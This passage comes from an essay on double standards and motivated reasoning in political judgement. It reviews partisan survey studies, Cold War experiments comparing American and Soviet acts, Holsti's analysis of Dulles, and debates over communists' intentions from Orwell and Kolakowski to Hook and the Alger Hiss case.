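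This seems to fit Kunda's account, in which people build a case for the conclusion they want, but the researchers randomised only the order of the articles, not whether students thought up defences. A student who already believed that the prosecution was political may therefore have found defences easier to write. A Republican who had spent months hearing Trump's lawyers on the news would also have more defences to list, even without wanting a particular conclusion.

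Trump was a candidate, and an elected Democrat brought the charges against him. Hunter Biden was a candidate's relative, and the special counsel who prosecuted him worked under his father's Justice Department. Someone of either party who asked who stood to gain would therefore find more to suspect in Trump's case. A Democrat could answer that Hunter Biden's prosecutor had first become a US attorney under Trump and that Republicans in Congress were pressing for tougher charges. It can thus be reasonable to suspect either prosecution, but suspecting only prosecutions of one's own side needs more explanation. A sample of students at one university can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is.

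### Elon Musk changes sides

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said he had voted for Democrats in the past. In 2022 he bought Twitter and announced that he would vote Republican. He spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, and in early 2025 he led the new administration's drive to cut federal jobs and spending. In PRRI (2025), 34% of Americans viewed him favourably in March 2025 and 33% in May, while the share with a very unfavourable view rose from 43% to 47%.

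Totals like these can hide large, opposing shifts in the two parties. The national figure for Gallup's question about moral example was 59% in 1994 and 58% in 2019, although Democrats and Republicans had swapped positions between 1999 and 2019. But even a complete reversal in how the two parties saw Musk would be weak evidence of a double standard, because his conduct changed along with his allegiance. Without applying a double standard, a Democrat could admire him for making electric cars and dislike him for firing civil servants, and a Republican could do the opposite.

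A better test would ask about something that Musk's move couldn't have changed, such as why he went into electric cars. If Democrats who once credited him with concern for the climate now said he had only ever wanted money, they would be reinterpreting his past motive to fit their new view of him as an opponent. They might reply that his later conduct had taught them something about him. That defence would be stronger if they had also revised their view of people who moved toward their own party.

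### Scandals and suspicions of pandering

The central difficulty is distinguishing motivated reasoning from the effect of different prior beliefs. Clinton's supporters and critics, for example, would have reached different verdicts on the Lewinsky affair in either case. In *Mass Response to the Lewinsky Scandal: Motivated Reasoning or Bayesian Updating?* (2000), the political scientist Mark Fischle therefore examined how people judged the allegations themselves. He concluded that motivated reasoning fitted better, because people's earlier feelings about Clinton affected how credible and important they found the allegations.

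Disagreement about the story's importance is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than disagreement about its credibility. Someone who already thinks a president is honest has a fair reason to doubt a story in which he lies, so prior beliefs alone could explain a difference over credibility. Whether an affair with an intern matters in a president is a question of standards, and the answer shouldn't depend on having liked him beforehand.

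Paul Goren's *Character Weakness, Partisan Bias, and Presidential Evaluation* (2002) examines how people turn a view of a candidate's character into an overall opinion. Goren argued that partisans look for character weaknesses in the other party's candidate and then rely on them more heavily. A voter with one standard may see more dishonesty in one candidate than in another, perhaps correctly, but should count the same amount of dishonesty equally against an ally and an opponent.

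People also suspect politicians of pandering, a form of bad faith in which a speaker tells an audience what it wants to hear, whether or not the speaker believes it. In *The Pandering Politicians of Suspicious Minds* (2002), Kathleen McGraw, Milton Lodge and Jeffrey Jones reported experiments in which disagreement with a politician's position contributed to this suspicion. A listener who applied a consistent standard would look mainly at whether the audience already held the view, and would be as wary of statements they agreed with as of those they disagreed with. Naive realism may explain this difference, because a listener who finds a position obviously wrong can more easily believe that a clever politician is only pretending to hold it.

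Disagreeing with a politician can make people doubt the politician's sincerity without making them reject everything the politician says. Franks and Hesami (2021), in *Seeking Evidence of The MAGA Cult and Trump Derangement Syndrome*, tested the common insults that Trump's supporters accept anything he says and his critics reject anything he says. They showed 394 people a statement that supported, opposed or was neutral about electing presidents by national popular vote, and attributed it either to Trump or to an unnamed pundit. People who gave themselves any chance of voting for Trump agreed more when they thought the words were his (4.64 against 3.82 on a 7-point scale). Those who gave themselves no chance agreed about equally whichever source they were given (3.48 against 3.42).

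Trump's supporters also showed a bias in a study of the 2020 vote count. Researchers asked Trump and Biden voters about counting every vote when further counting was likely to help one candidate or the other. Trump's opponents showed no matching bias in either study, or in a third about renaming a football team. A consistent standard can't explain the supporters' answers about the vote count, because a rule that officials should count all the votes gives the same answer whoever is behind. Following Trump on a voting system is easier to defend, because people often take advice from a politician they trust.

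On the questions tested, the results are evidence against the claim that Trump's critics reflexively oppose his positions. But Franks and Hesami measured agreement with those positions, not beliefs about his motives, so critics could still be biased about why he holds them. A critic can agree with Trump about the popular vote and be certain that he favours it only because it would help him win.

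## Cold War studies of American and Soviet actions

During the Cold War, Americans often judged rival countries rather than rival parties. The United States and the Soviet Union did many of the same things, such as testing nuclear weapons, arming their allies and sending aid to poorer countries. Psychologists could therefore ask people about pairs of real acts that differed mainly in which country did them.

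### Fifty acts by two countries

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published a study in which 27 American students rated 50 pairs of identical or similar acts, one by the United States and one by the Soviet Union. The students rated the American act more favourably in 45 pairs, and 30 of those differences were statistically significant. If the students had not cared which country acted, the American act would on average have been rated higher in about 25 pairs, with two or three significant differences. With so few students, only fairly large differences could reach significance, so some of the other 15 may also have been real.

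Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, repeated the exercise with 320 first-year students and found the same double standard. It was most extreme for warlike and competitive acts, fairly small for conciliatory acts, and almost absent for acts concerning the free flow of information.

The students gave the Soviet Union nearly as much credit for conciliatory acts as they gave their own country, which suggests that they did not generally hold an inherent bad faith model. Someone who did would see a Soviet peace offer as a trick and rate it far below an American one.

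Self-interest could explain much of the rest. Soviet missiles threatened American students and American missiles protected them, so they had reason to prefer the American ones whatever they thought of either government's motives. Oskamp and Hartry measured how favourably students viewed an act, and people can dislike a threatening act without thinking the other side is wicked.

Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though, because two-sided information made the students' attitudes more neutral. In particular, they became less favourable toward American acts that were warlike or expressed disapproval of other nations. Part of the double standard must therefore have been leniency toward their own country. In Claassen and Ensley's experiment on campaign tricks, by contrast, the double standard came entirely from harshness toward the other party.

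Richard Ashmore and colleagues tested the double standard in an experiment in 1979. Ten years later, Gordon Sande and colleagues asked more directly about intentions by having students explain why a country had acted as it did. American students attributed better motives to an act when they thought the United States had done it. Disliking a threat can't explain this result as easily, because the students were explaining the act, not saying whether they welcomed it.

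*Ingroup Biases and the U.S.-Soviet Conflict* (1989) reports a similar result from a questionnaire given to adults at an American community college. The respondents interpreted both governments' actions in ways that preserved their good opinion of the United States and their bad opinion of the Soviet Union. Their opinion of the Soviets was related to how they interpreted Soviet acts, but either could have influenced the other, since people who had seen the Soviet Union behave badly had reason to think badly of it.

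Comparing Americans with people from another country helps separate the effect of national loyalty from that of knowledge of Soviet conduct. Eagles and Tobin (1992), in *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, gave American and French-Canadian university students parallel questionnaires, using Oskamp's statements that still applied and some newer ones. Both groups showed a double standard, but it was stronger among the Americans. Gender, education and party affiliation generally made no significant difference.

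The French-Canadian students were not defending their own country, so loyalty to the United States can't be the only cause of the gap. They may have known the same damaging facts about the Soviet Union as the Americans, or read news with the same slant. Canada was also an American ally in NATO, so they may have felt they were on the same side. The gap was larger among Americans, perhaps because national loyalty added to these shared causes, though Americans may also have felt more threatened. Students in a country allied with neither power would have made a better comparison.

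### Reporters from both sides

In 1948 the survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley tested whether Americans would apply the same rule to the United States and the Soviet Union. They asked some people whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send news back to their own countries, and 37% said yes. They asked others the same question after first asking whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, and 73% of this group said the United States should admit communist reporters.

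Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. The survey researcher Tom Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, published their results in enough detail to show how many people gave each pair of answers:

| Would admit | Asked about communist reporters first | Asked about American reporters first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 57% | 74% |
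| Neither | 33% | 14% |
| American reporters only | 9% | 9% |
| Communist reporters only | 1% | 3% |

When people were asked only one of the questions, or asked it first, 83% said Russia should admit American reporters and 57% said the United States should admit communist ones, a gap of 25 points. Whichever question came first, only 9% of people favoured American reporters across their two answers. The double standard was clear when researchers compared different people's first answers, but it nearly vanished when the same person answered both questions.

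People who had just claimed a right for American reporters tended to extend it to communists, while some who had just refused it to communists became willing to refuse it to Americans too. Smith found this second change only among people who would bar communist reporters, but there were only 114 of them across the two groups.

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, explain the effect by a "norm of evenhandedness", the rule that two rivals deserve the same treatment. They argue that asking about one side first changes answers about the other only if people accept this rule, favour one side, and do not think of the rule until the second question. They tested this in the United States and nine other countries with a different pair of rivals, asking whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to contribute money to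 political campaigns. Support for allowing business contributions was about 4 to 6 points higher when people answered about unions first in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where the conditions held.

Someone could justify treating the two kinds of reporter differently, because communist reporters worked for state-controlled newspapers and some might have been spies. But anyone relying on that argument could have kept to it after hearing both questions, and few did. Some people may have changed their answers only to avoid looking unfair to an interviewer, but even they must have recognised the rule that both sides should be treated alike.

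The question in the reporters experiment was about a right that is easy to grant equally. A double standard about motives is harder to recognise, because a person can accept that both countries deserve fair judgement and still believe that one of them means harm. The experiment therefore gives some support to imagining the sides reversed as a remedy, but doesn't show that this would change anyone's mind about Soviet intentions.

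### Dulles and the inherent bad faith model

Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied a single observer, John Foster Dulles, who was secretary of state under President Dwight Eisenhower from 1953 to 1959. Holsti started from the idea that leaders act on their image of a situation, which may differ from the situation itself. He wanted to know how Dulles's wider beliefs affected the way Dulles interpreted new information about the Soviet Union.

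Holsti collected more than 400 documents containing Dulles's public statements, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. From these he extracted about 3,500 assertions about the Soviet Union. A sentence that called Soviet policy aggressive and the Soviet economy weak would count as two. He scored each assertion for direction and strength on one of four scales:

- whether Soviet policy toward the United States was friendly or hostile;
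- whether the Soviet Union was strong or weak;
- whether its foreign policy was succeeding or failing;
- whether the Soviet Union was, in general, good or bad.

He then compared how the scores rose and fell over time. If Dulles had been judging the Soviet Union by its conduct, his general opinion of it should have improved whenever he thought its policy had become less hostile. His opinion hardly changed, but in those periods he tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful.

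In May 1956, the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, which could have been a sign of peaceful aims. Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. By this reasoning, a smaller Soviet army was no better for the United States and might be worse.

Holsti called this way of thinking the inherent bad faith model. Like the critic in the earlier example who attributes every concession to weakness, Dulles thought Soviet leaders became more accommodating only when they were weak or failing. This belief may have encouraged him to keep up the pressure.

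Dulles had some grounds for attributing Soviet concessions to weakness, and he may have been right in some cases. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, and an economy short of workers could use the soldiers it released. Holsti's evidence against Dulles is that he gave this explanation so regularly while his opinion of the Soviet Union stayed the same.

Holsti studied only Dulles, so his work can't show whether other American officials of the period would have scored the same way. In 1981 Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr compared Dulles with President John F. Kennedy and with Henry Kissinger, secretary of state in the 1970s, and found that Dulles fitted Holsti's model better than either of them. An American leader could therefore oppose the Soviet Union and still let its conduct affect his opinion of it.

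The comparison isn't entirely fair to Dulles, because the three men dealt with the Soviet Union at different times. Kissinger was in office during détente, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed major agreements on nuclear weapons and European security. He may have changed his view more readily because he had better reasons to.

The other doubt is whether Dulles's public statements reflected what he thought. He had to keep Congress willing to pay for defence and keep American allies together, and admitting that Moscow had softened would have helped with neither. Historians can get closer to what he thought by reading the government's internal records. In *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, Ullrich (2014) used archives to trace how American officials reacted to the changes that followed Joseph Stalin's death in 1953.

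The records partly support Holsti. For three years most American policymakers rejected signs that the Soviet Union was changing. Domestic politics, relations with allies and public opinion all played a part, but Ullrich thinks the main cause was a fixed belief that the new leaders were expansionist Stalinists determined to destroy the West. Some of the thinking he describes closely fits Holsti's model, since Americans could see the Soviet retreat from Stalinism as a new danger.

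But some evidence did change the belief. In February 1956, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a closed session of a Communist Party congress. Ullrich argues that the congress began to weaken the belief, and that by the end of the year Eisenhower and Dulles no longer regarded the Soviet leaders as Stalinist. In his account, this change eventually made détente possible.

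The speech was harder to explain away than a troop cut. Khrushchev attacked Stalin, under whom he and his colleagues had risen, in front of their own party, and risked discrediting the whole Soviet system. A leader who only wanted to deceive the West would have had little reason to do this in secret. In terms of Bayes' rule, the speech was much more probable if the Soviet leaders had changed than if they were pretending.

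Ullrich and Holsti can both be partly right. Dulles could have come to believe that Khrushchev was not another Stalin without believing that he meant well. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in November 1956, which gave Dulles a new reason to doubt Khrushchev's intentions. Ullrich's evidence does rule out the strictest version of the model, in which nothing the adversary does can change the observer's view. It also suggests that researchers who study only public statements will make officials look more rigid than they are.

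### How much Soviet conduct explains

Smith, in *The Polls*, collected surveys from the 1950s to the early 1980s in which Americans' opinions of the Soviet Union changed a great deal. This suggests that ordinary Americans did not hold a fixed belief in Soviet hostility regardless of what the Soviet government did. In October 1953, 88.5% of Americans gave Russia an unfavourable rating. By July 1973, during détente, only 30% did. In January 1980, just after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the figure was 73%.

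Beliefs about Soviet aims also moved. The Roper polling organisation asked people several times to choose the best description of Russia's main objective in the world:

| Russia's main objective | Oct–Nov 1979 | Feb 1980 | Nov 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect itself against attack | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| To compete with the US for influence | 30% | 18% | 21% |
| World domination, without starting a major war | 37% | 34% | 38% |
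| World domination, even at the risk of a major war | 18% | 39% | 28% |
| Don't know | 6% | 4% | 8% |

The share of Americans who thought Russia would risk a major war to dominate the world more than doubled within a few months of the invasion, then fell by about half that increase. An invasion is evidence of what a government is willing to risk, so this looks more like learning than a fixed prejudice. Many Americans may have overreacted at first or been repeating what politicians and newspapers told them.

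The polls show that Soviet conduct affected Americans' opinions of the Soviet Union, but not whether Americans would have judged similar conduct by their own government the same way. Oskamp's design addresses that question, but identical descriptions can conceal relevant differences. By 1962, for example, each country had placed nuclear missiles close to the other's territory, the Americans in Turkey and the Soviets in Cuba. Distance alone would give no reason to condemn one deployment and excuse the other, but other differences might.

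But the United States had announced its agreement with Turkey, whereas Soviet officials assured Washington that they were sending Cuba only defensive weapons. That was bad faith, and Americans who learned of it had good reason to trust later Soviet assurances less. Such knowledge justifies some of the gap in the students' ratings, and perhaps a larger share of the gap in the motives they assigned.

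The Soviet lie about Cuba doesn't fully justify Americans' harsher judgment of Moscow, because the United States also deceived its rival. When Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the US government said the plane had been doing weather research, until Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and in custody. An American who counted the lie about Cuba but forgot the one about the U-2 would be using accurate knowledge selectively, much as Kunda described. A fair-minded observer might still have distrusted Moscow more, since it imprisoned the critics who could have exposed its lies, but would also have thought somewhat less of Washington. Oskamp and Hartry's students similarly thought somewhat less of American warlike acts when they heard both sides.

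## Disputes over whether communists meant well

Oskamp's students compared acts by two governments. In a related dispute, Western writers argued for decades about whether communists, both at home and in Moscow, meant well. These disputes lack the controls of an experiment, because the people and regimes being compared differed in far more than their politics. But the writers gave reasons, and a reader can check whether those writers would accept the same reasons from the other side. Such cases can show that people used a double standard and how they defended it, but not how common it was, and they seldom show whether wishes or beliefs caused it.

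### Orwell and Aron on the double standard

The English writer George Orwell described the double standard in *Notes on Nationalism* (1945). He used "nationalism" for the habit of identifying with any group or cause, such as a nation, a church or communism, and placing it beyond moral criticism. People with this habit, he wrote, judge actions good or bad "according to who does them". He cited the News Chronicle, a Liberal newspaper, which had printed photographs of Russians hanged by the Germans as an example of barbarity. A year or two later it printed, with approval, almost identical photographs of Germans hanged by the Russians. The editors might have had a defence if the hanged Germans had committed murder and the hanged Russians had not, but Orwell gave no details.

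Orwell thought loyalty also affected what people knew. Hitler's English admirers avoided learning about the concentration camp at Dachau for about six years, and most English admirers of the Soviet Union had missed the Ukrainian famine of 1933, which killed millions. People can more easily build the kind of case Kunda described if they never learn the awkward facts.

Orwell also accused a minority of intellectual pacifists of really being moved by hatred of Western democracy and admiration for totalitarianism. His evidence was that they condemned violence almost only when Western countries used it. That is evidence of a double standard, but not of the motive he named. A British pacifist may criticise Britain most because it is the one government he has any hope of influencing. Orwell conceded that he had exaggerated for the sake of clarity and that people could adopt a nationalistic creed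 in good faith. He denied that all causes were equally bad, since "some causes are objectively better than others".

Ten years later the French sociologist Raymond Aron made a narrower complaint in *The Opium of the Intellectuals*. He asked why some writers showed no mercy to the failings of democracies but tolerated terrible crimes committed in the name of the correct doctrine. He argued that words such as "Left", "Revolution" and "Proletariat" had become sacred, so that no fact about a communist country could count against them.

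Aron thus blamed a doctrine, while Orwell blamed loyalty to a side. In one of Orwell's examples, the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek had hundreds of communists killed in 1927, by boiling them alive according to Orwell, yet within ten years he was a hero of the Left because he had joined the anti-fascist camp. This example fits loyalty better, since Chiang had never professed the right doctrine. But neither writer counted cases, and both chose examples that suited their argument. We can't tell from them whether intellectuals were more prone to the double standard than other people, although Orwell thought they were.

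### Why people excused the Soviet Union

The French historian François Furet, a communist in his youth, argued in *The Passing of an Illusion* (1995) that communism owed much of its appeal in the West to presenting itself as the great opponent of fascism. The British historian Eric Hobsbawm, who belonged to the Communist Party for most of his life, agreed that this had made Europe's communist parties popular. But he denied that most of the people who overlooked Stalin's crimes were deluding themselves. He argued that Hitler threatened both the democracies and the Soviet Union, and that nobody could defeat him without Soviet help. Hobsbawm cited an American poll from early 1939 in which 83% of respondents preferred a Soviet victory in a war with Germany, even though Americans strongly disliked communism at the time.

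Hobsbawm's argument is a good defence of the alliance with Stalin, and perhaps of saying little about his crimes during the war, but it is no reason to believe that he meant well. The Americans in the poll don't seem to have believed that he did, since they could prefer his victory while distrusting him. A writer who praised Stalin's humanity while knowing better acted in bad faith, even if the cause was good. One who came to believe the praise because it helped the alliance was engaging in motivated reasoning. The defence also doesn't cover the period from August 1939 to June 1941, when the Soviet Union had a pact with Germany and loyal communists defended the pact.

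In *Political Pilgrims* (1981), the sociologist Paul Hollander studied Western intellectuals who toured the Soviet Union, China or Cuba and came home full of praise. He argued that many were estranged from their own societies and hoped to find a better one, and that their hosts took care to show them what they hoped to see. Their praise could therefore have come from wishful thinking, misinformation or both. A visitor who saw only a model prison had some excuse for thinking well of the country's prisons, though less if he never asked to see another. Since nearly all the visitors arrived hopeful and were given guided tours, we can't determine from their reports which mattered more.

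### Kolakowski and Thompson

In 1973 the English historian E. P. Thompson published a hundred-page open letter to the Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski. Both had been communists who rebelled against Stalinism. Thompson had left the British party in 1956, and the Polish party had expelled Kolakowski in 1966. Thompson felt that Kolakowski had since betrayed their common cause. Thompson still professed allegiance to the communist movement for what it might become, partly out of solidarity with reformers like Kolakowski who had worked inside it. He refused to define communist societies only by their rulers.

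In *My Correct Views on Everything*, Kolakowski (1974) answered that Thompson judged similar cases by moral standards when capitalists were to blame and by historical standards when communists were. As an example, he described a conversation with a Latin American revolutionary who condemned torture in Brazil as a moral outrage but excused it in Cuba because Cuba was a small country under threat from the United States. Kolakowski replied that if torture is inadmissible, it is inadmissible in Cuba too. If a threat can excuse it, nobody can condemn the Brazilian police merely for torturing people. The revolutionary could still argue that Brazil faced no comparable threat, but he would then be objecting to the lack of an excuse rather than to torture itself.

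Thompson had written that fifty years is too short a time for a historian to judge a new social system. Kolakowski asked how many years Thompson had needed to judge the military regimes in Greece and Chile. The Chilean generals had seized power only in September 1973.

Kolakowski also described a way of reasoning that no fact could contradict. Those who used it blamed capitalism for whatever went wrong in capitalist countries and also for whatever went wrong in socialist ones, which they attributed to remnants of the old society or to hostile encirclement. This is the reverse of the inherent bad faith model, because it starts from a fixed high opinion of the Soviet Union rather than the fixed low one Dulles held.

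The description fits Thompson only in part, since Soviet conduct had driven him out of the party. Kolakowski was also sometimes unfair to him. Thompson had said that communism showed a "most human face" from 1917 to the early 1920s and again from the battle of Stalingrad to 1946. Kolakowski listed what Soviet rulers did in those years, including closing an elected parliament by force and deporting whole nationalities. He then offered three explanations of the remark: Thompson did not know these facts, he was using the words in some private sense, or he thought all was well so long as the party did not murder its own leaders. Kolakowski soon withdrew the last one. He did not consider that Thompson might have been thinking of the hopes of ordinary communists, which would fit Thompson's refusal to define communism by its rulers.

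Kolakowski complained that Thompson kept attributing to him opinions that Thompson thought followed from those Kolakowski had stated. Even if one belief implies another, a person can hold the first without holding the second. Many accusations of bad intent result from the same mistake.

Kolakowski advised assuming, when dealing with opponents, that everybody has "some good points and some good intentions", and admitted that neither he nor Thompson was very good at this. But he did not think a movement deserved any support for its good points. He noted that the Nazis had been right that the Versailles Treaty was shameful and that German democracy was corrupt.

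### The argument from good intentions

Kolakowski's comparison with the Nazis leads to the main argument for judging communists more mildly. Set out in steps, it is:

1. Communism aimed to free all people from oppression, whereas Nazism aimed at the rule of one race over others.
2. Moral judgement should take account of what people were trying to bring about, as well as what they did.
3. Communists therefore deserve a milder verdict than Nazis, even where they killed as many people.

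The first two steps have much in their favor. Ordinary morality and criminal law both distinguish harms by intent. Traverso argues in *The New Anti-Communism* that Stalinism's "mountain of ruins and dead" did not erase communism's origins in Enlightenment humanism. A sincere communist could want everyone to flourish, whereas a sincere Nazi wanted some people to rule and others to suffer or die, so his sincerity did nothing to excuse him.

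Even Aron, a critic of leniency toward communists, once defended a version of the argument. According to Malia's *Judging Nazism and Communism*, he held that Nazism was worse because it exterminated people as an end in itself, while communism did so as a means to another end. The distinction is real, but it excuses less than it seems to, because people who kill as a means still intend the killing, and most murderers have some further purpose.

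One reply is that communists were never really aiming at emancipation. The Wilson Center's *Understanding Radical Evil* argues that Leninism opposed individual rights from the outset and that the party put its own interests above justice. In their early years in power, the Bolsheviks suppressed other socialists as well as their class enemies, which supports this view. But rulers who sincerely believed that only their party could free humanity might have done the same, so this conduct doesn't settle the question. Private records are better evidence. Historians who read the Soviet archives after 1991, among them Stephen Kotkin, found that Stalin and his colleagues used much the same Marxist language in private as in public. That makes it hard to treat the doctrine as a mere pretext, though they may also have enjoyed the power it gave them.

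If the leaders were sincere, this strengthens a second reply, that their good aim helped to license the killing. In *On the Moral Blindness of Communism* (2001), the social theorist Steven Lukes argues that people need rights because they are partly selfish, goods are scarce, values conflict and human knowledge is limited. Marxism promised a future without any of these conditions, and its followers learned to see rights as something humanity would outgrow. They could therefore disregard the rights of living people and still believe they were serving human happiness.

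Lukes uses this to explain why communist leaders thought mass killing was permissible, not why they thought it was necessary. It can't fully explain even why they thought it permissible, because other Marxists read the same texts and objected. Karl Kautsky, one of the best-known Marxists of his time, condemned the Bolshevik dictatorship from the beginning.

The third reply appeals to the victims. Malia cites the Soviet writers Vasily Grossman and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn and the Polish poet Aleksander Wat, who held that mass murder is mass murder whatever its ideology. This is convincing about the harm, since a child who starves because of a plan to build socialism loses as much as any other starving child, but it doesn't show that everyone responsible is equally to blame. Malia adds that these writers thought crimes committed in the name of humanity were in a sense more perverse than open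 criminality. Anyone who believes this accepts the second step of the argument, that professed aims affect the verdict, but thinks humane aims make it harsher.

The weakest part of the argument is the word "communists" in its conclusion, because it can mean the doctrine's founders, the rulers who ordered the killings, or a Paris factory worker who joined the party in 1936 to stop fascism. The worker's hopes matter to how we judge him, especially if he knew nothing of the killings, but they don't make Stalin less guilty. Stalin's crimes are also poor evidence of what the worker wanted.

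### The Black Book

*The Black Book of Communism* (1997), a French collection edited by the historian Stéphane Courtois, turned the argument into a public quarrel. Courtois compared 100 million victims of communism with 25 million victims of Nazism. According to *The Black Book of Communism in Pan-European Perspective*, people often cite these figures as settled fact without mentioning the dispute that followed. Courtois also suggested that the starvation of a Ukrainian child from a family the Soviet state classed as rich peasants was "equal to" the starvation of a Jewish child in the Warsaw ghetto.

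Two of Courtois's co-authors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, rejected what they called a "glib comparison". Times Higher Education's *Red, the colour of stars and blood* reports that they accused him of trying to turn a serious historical study into a militant political tract. The French government at the time included three communists, and a leader of the far-right National Front called the book "the Nuremberg of Communism". None of this affects whether the numbers are right. Werth and Margolin had written parts of the book, so they were hardly trying to hide the crimes it described.

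Courtois also accused Western scholars of keeping silent about communist crimes out of cowardice or indifference. Lukes answers with a long list of scholars who had written about them, from Hannah Arendt to Robert Conquest. Malia, who wrote the foreword to the American edition, claimed that there would be a double standard as long as there was a left and a right. He was explaining the views of millions of people by their camp alone. Lukes calls the claim a travesty, because parts of the left had opposed communism since 1917.

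Others made a more modest complaint about unequal attention. Garton Ash (1998), in *The black and the red*, borrowed the phrase "asymmetry of indulgence" to describe the West's milder memory of communism. *How Can We "Reconcile" Communist and Nazi Legacies?*, a 1995 article, gives the example of liberals' scorn for President Ronald Reagan when he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

Some of the imbalance has an innocent explanation, which Malia himself gives in his essay for The National Interest. The Nazis lost the war, so historians had their archives from 1945 and the Allies put their leaders on trial. Soviet records stayed secret until 1991, and no major communist leader stood trial. Malia still calls the difference in attention a double standard. But a reader who had heard much more about Auschwitz than about the Soviet camps might judge Nazism more harshly for that reason alone.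 The charge of a double standard is fairer against people who knew the facts about both and excused one.

### Communists as conspirators

The opposite error was more common in the United States, and it too had a serious defender in Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University and former Marxist. Hook distinguished heretics from conspirators. In *Heresy, Yes* (1950), he argued that a liberal society must protect heretics, who openly hold unpopular ideas, including communist ones. Conspirators, by his definition, work in secret and break the rules of open debate. Hook considered members of the Communist Party conspirators, citing Lenin's instructions to use stratagems and illegal methods in every country, even the freest.

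Hook applied the distinction to university teachers. The party had told members in 1937 to inject "Marxist-Leninist analysis" into every class, and it expelled people who strayed from its line. He concluded that membership made someone unfit to teach, even without evidence of classroom misconduct. In *Not Mindful Enough*, Hook (1952) added that universities could not take a communist's good conduct at face value, because "the presumption of good faith is lacking". A teacher who was hiding indoctrination would also behave well when watched.

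This resembles Dulles's reasoning, since good conduct no longer counts in a person's favour. Hook, however, had independent grounds for suspicion in the party's own rules, and he accepted that a teacher could escape suspicion by resigning. But he also said that universities could not find out what communists did in their classrooms without intolerable spying, and the party would have had the same trouble. Its purges could remove members who dissented openly, but they are weak evidence that those who remained were indoctrinating students.

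Alexander Meiklejohn, a philosopher and former president of Amherst College, replied to Hook in 1949. He argued that professors belonged to the party because they held communist beliefs, not the other way around, and that they could leave if they changed their minds. On this view, a communist who followed the party line was expressing a conviction rather than obeying an order. That would be true of many members, but it is less convincing for the times when the line suddenly reversed, as it did in 1939. Members who reversed with it must have been deferring to the party on at least some questions.

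Another critic, the socialist writer Irving Howe, disliked the Communist Party as much as Hook did. In *Intellectual Freedom and Stalinists* (1949), he granted that members formally gave up some of their intellectual independence, but pointed out that joining brought them only discrimination and hardship, which suggests they joined out of conviction. He also explained their secrecy better, noting that professors who admitted to being communists could lose their jobs, so an honest one had as much reason to keep quiet as a conspirator. Communist professors had been fairly open on campus during the war, when Americans tolerated them more.

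Howe thought universities should judge teachers by how they taught. The poet Mark Van Doren gave the same answer when students at Columbia University put the question to professors there, according to Time's *Education*. He said that a communist or a Christian Scientist who deliberately distorted the truth should lose his job.

The University of Washington had already chosen the other rule. After a state legislative committee spent a year and a half looking for communists, the university brought charges against six professors. It later dropped the misconduct charge against five, leaving only their past or present party membership at issue. Most of the faculty committee that heard the case opposed dismissing those five, but the university's regents dismissed two of them, along with the sixth professor, and put the other three on probation. Hook had wanted faculties, not regents, to make such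 decisions.

Non-communists also came under suspicion. Another Washington professor, Melvin Rader, spent much time and money proving he had no connection with the party. Hook himself criticised "frightened reactionaries" who called every progressive idea communist and regarded liberals as dupes or accomplices.

Senator Joseph McCarthy went further than calling his opponents dupes. In a 1951 Senate speech, he accused George Marshall, the former army chief of staff and secretary of state, of serving a vast conspiracy. He argued that if Marshall were merely stupid, the laws of probability would have made some of his decisions good for the country. The argument has a valid form, since consistent harm is better evidence of malice than occasional harm. But it works only if Marshall's decisions were uniformly harmful, and that was McCarthy's own judgment. To defend it, he had to explain away, among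 other things, the Marshall Plan, which helped western Europe recover and resist communism.

McCarthy's opponents could be careless with evidence too. The sociologist Helen Lynd reported that Albert Canwell, chairman of the Washington legislative committee, had said that anyone who insisted Black Americans faced discrimination was probably a communist. She did not name her sources, Canwell denied saying it, and nobody had kept a transcript. Howe, who detested the committee, saw no more reason to believe one side than the other.

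Soviet archives later gave some support to Hook's view of the party as an organisation. *Reconsidering American Communism* (1995) returns to his argument in a review of a book of Moscow documents, which show that the party had a secret apparatus with links to Soviet intelligence. But of the party's tens of thousands of members, historians have identified only a few hundred who helped Soviet spies. A presumption that members were conspirators would have been wrong about nearly all of them, at least with regard to spying.

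### Alger Hiss

The best-known accusation of the period was about one man's secret conduct, so evidence from archives could in principle settle it. Alger Hiss had been a clerk to a Supreme Court justice and then a senior official in the State Department. In 1948 Whittaker Chambers, a former communist who admitted he had been a Soviet spy, accused Hiss of being a communist and later of being a spy. Hiss denied it. In 1950 a jury convicted him of perjury for denying that he had passed documents to Chambers in 1938, and he spent almost four years in prison. He maintained his innocence until he died in 1996.

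Many people treated the case as a verdict on a whole political camp. Ehrman (2007), in *The Mystery of "ALES"*, writes that clearing Hiss would have helped the left recover its standing, while for conservatives his guilt proved that internal threats were real. In 1996 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's nominee to head the CIA, said on television that he wasn't sure Hiss was guilty, and the remark helped to end his nomination. Lowenthal, one of Hiss's lawyers, quotes a senator who said he would find it hard to support any nominee who did not believe Hiss was guilty. The senator may have thought that doubting the evidence showed poor judgement in an intelligence chief, but he was also using an opinion about one defendant to test a candidate's soundness.

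In the mid-1990s the US government released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had deciphered in the Venona programme. One, from March 1945, described an American agent code-named Ales, who the FBI had concluded was probably Alger Hiss. The historian Eduard Mark checked the movements of American officials who went on to Moscow after the Yalta conference of February 1945, and found that only Hiss fitted the whole description. In *The Mystery of Ales* (The American Scholar, 2007), Kai Bird and Svetlana Chervonnaya proposed another official, Wilder Foote. Their new evidence was a second cable, which placed Ales in Mexico City after Hiss had returned to Washington.

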